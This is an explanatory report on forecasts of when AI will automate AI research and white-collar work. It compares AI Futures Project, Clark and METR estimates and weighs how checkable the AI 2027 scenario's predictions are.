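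| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can take over all of AI research | Likely in 2027 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
| AI research without humans | A frontier model can train its successor on its own | 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
| Artificial general intelligence | AI can cheaply replace people in more than 95% of economic activity | Hard to imagine before the end of 2028 without several lucky breaks (*What Indicators Should We Watch*) |

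The AI Futures forecasters have changed their forecasts the most. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines. METR then published a report that the forecasters call the largest single influence on their November update. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. All of these dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development.

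thezvi thinks the direction is right but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also wonders why forecasters are so sensitive to the exact points on one company's graph. The forecasters themselves make their conclusion conditional on METR being right. METR would not be surprised by a true speedup of only 1.3 times, and with that figure much of the November change would lose its basis.

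Their record so far depends on which prediction you check. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarizes the original story as one in which agents gradually improve through 2026 and an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they traded some plausibility for detail.

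The forecasters calculate from METR's estimate that the speed of research is five months ahead of AI 2027. Naam calculates that the scenario's chart of the length of tasks agents can finish alone is more than 100 times too high for real work. AI 2027 had warned that benchmark times might differ a lot from real ones, but probably not by this much. Both calculations can be right, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so the company could have reached the scenario's speed without agents that work alone for months. Most of AI 2027's distinctive predictions are for 2027 and 2028, so nobody can check them yet.

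The events in the table also differ in how well they would tell the scenarios apart. Both scenarios include an automated coder, since code is among the easiest work to check. Clark's event could also happen in either one, because by his own account AI might train its successor through routine engineering, and the successor might be only a little better. A system that can automate all white-collar work would be far stronger evidence against the slower scenario, because much of that work has no good grader.

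Clark's numbers imply that if no model has trained its own successor by the end of 2027, there is about a 43% chance that one will in 2028. If none has by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new.
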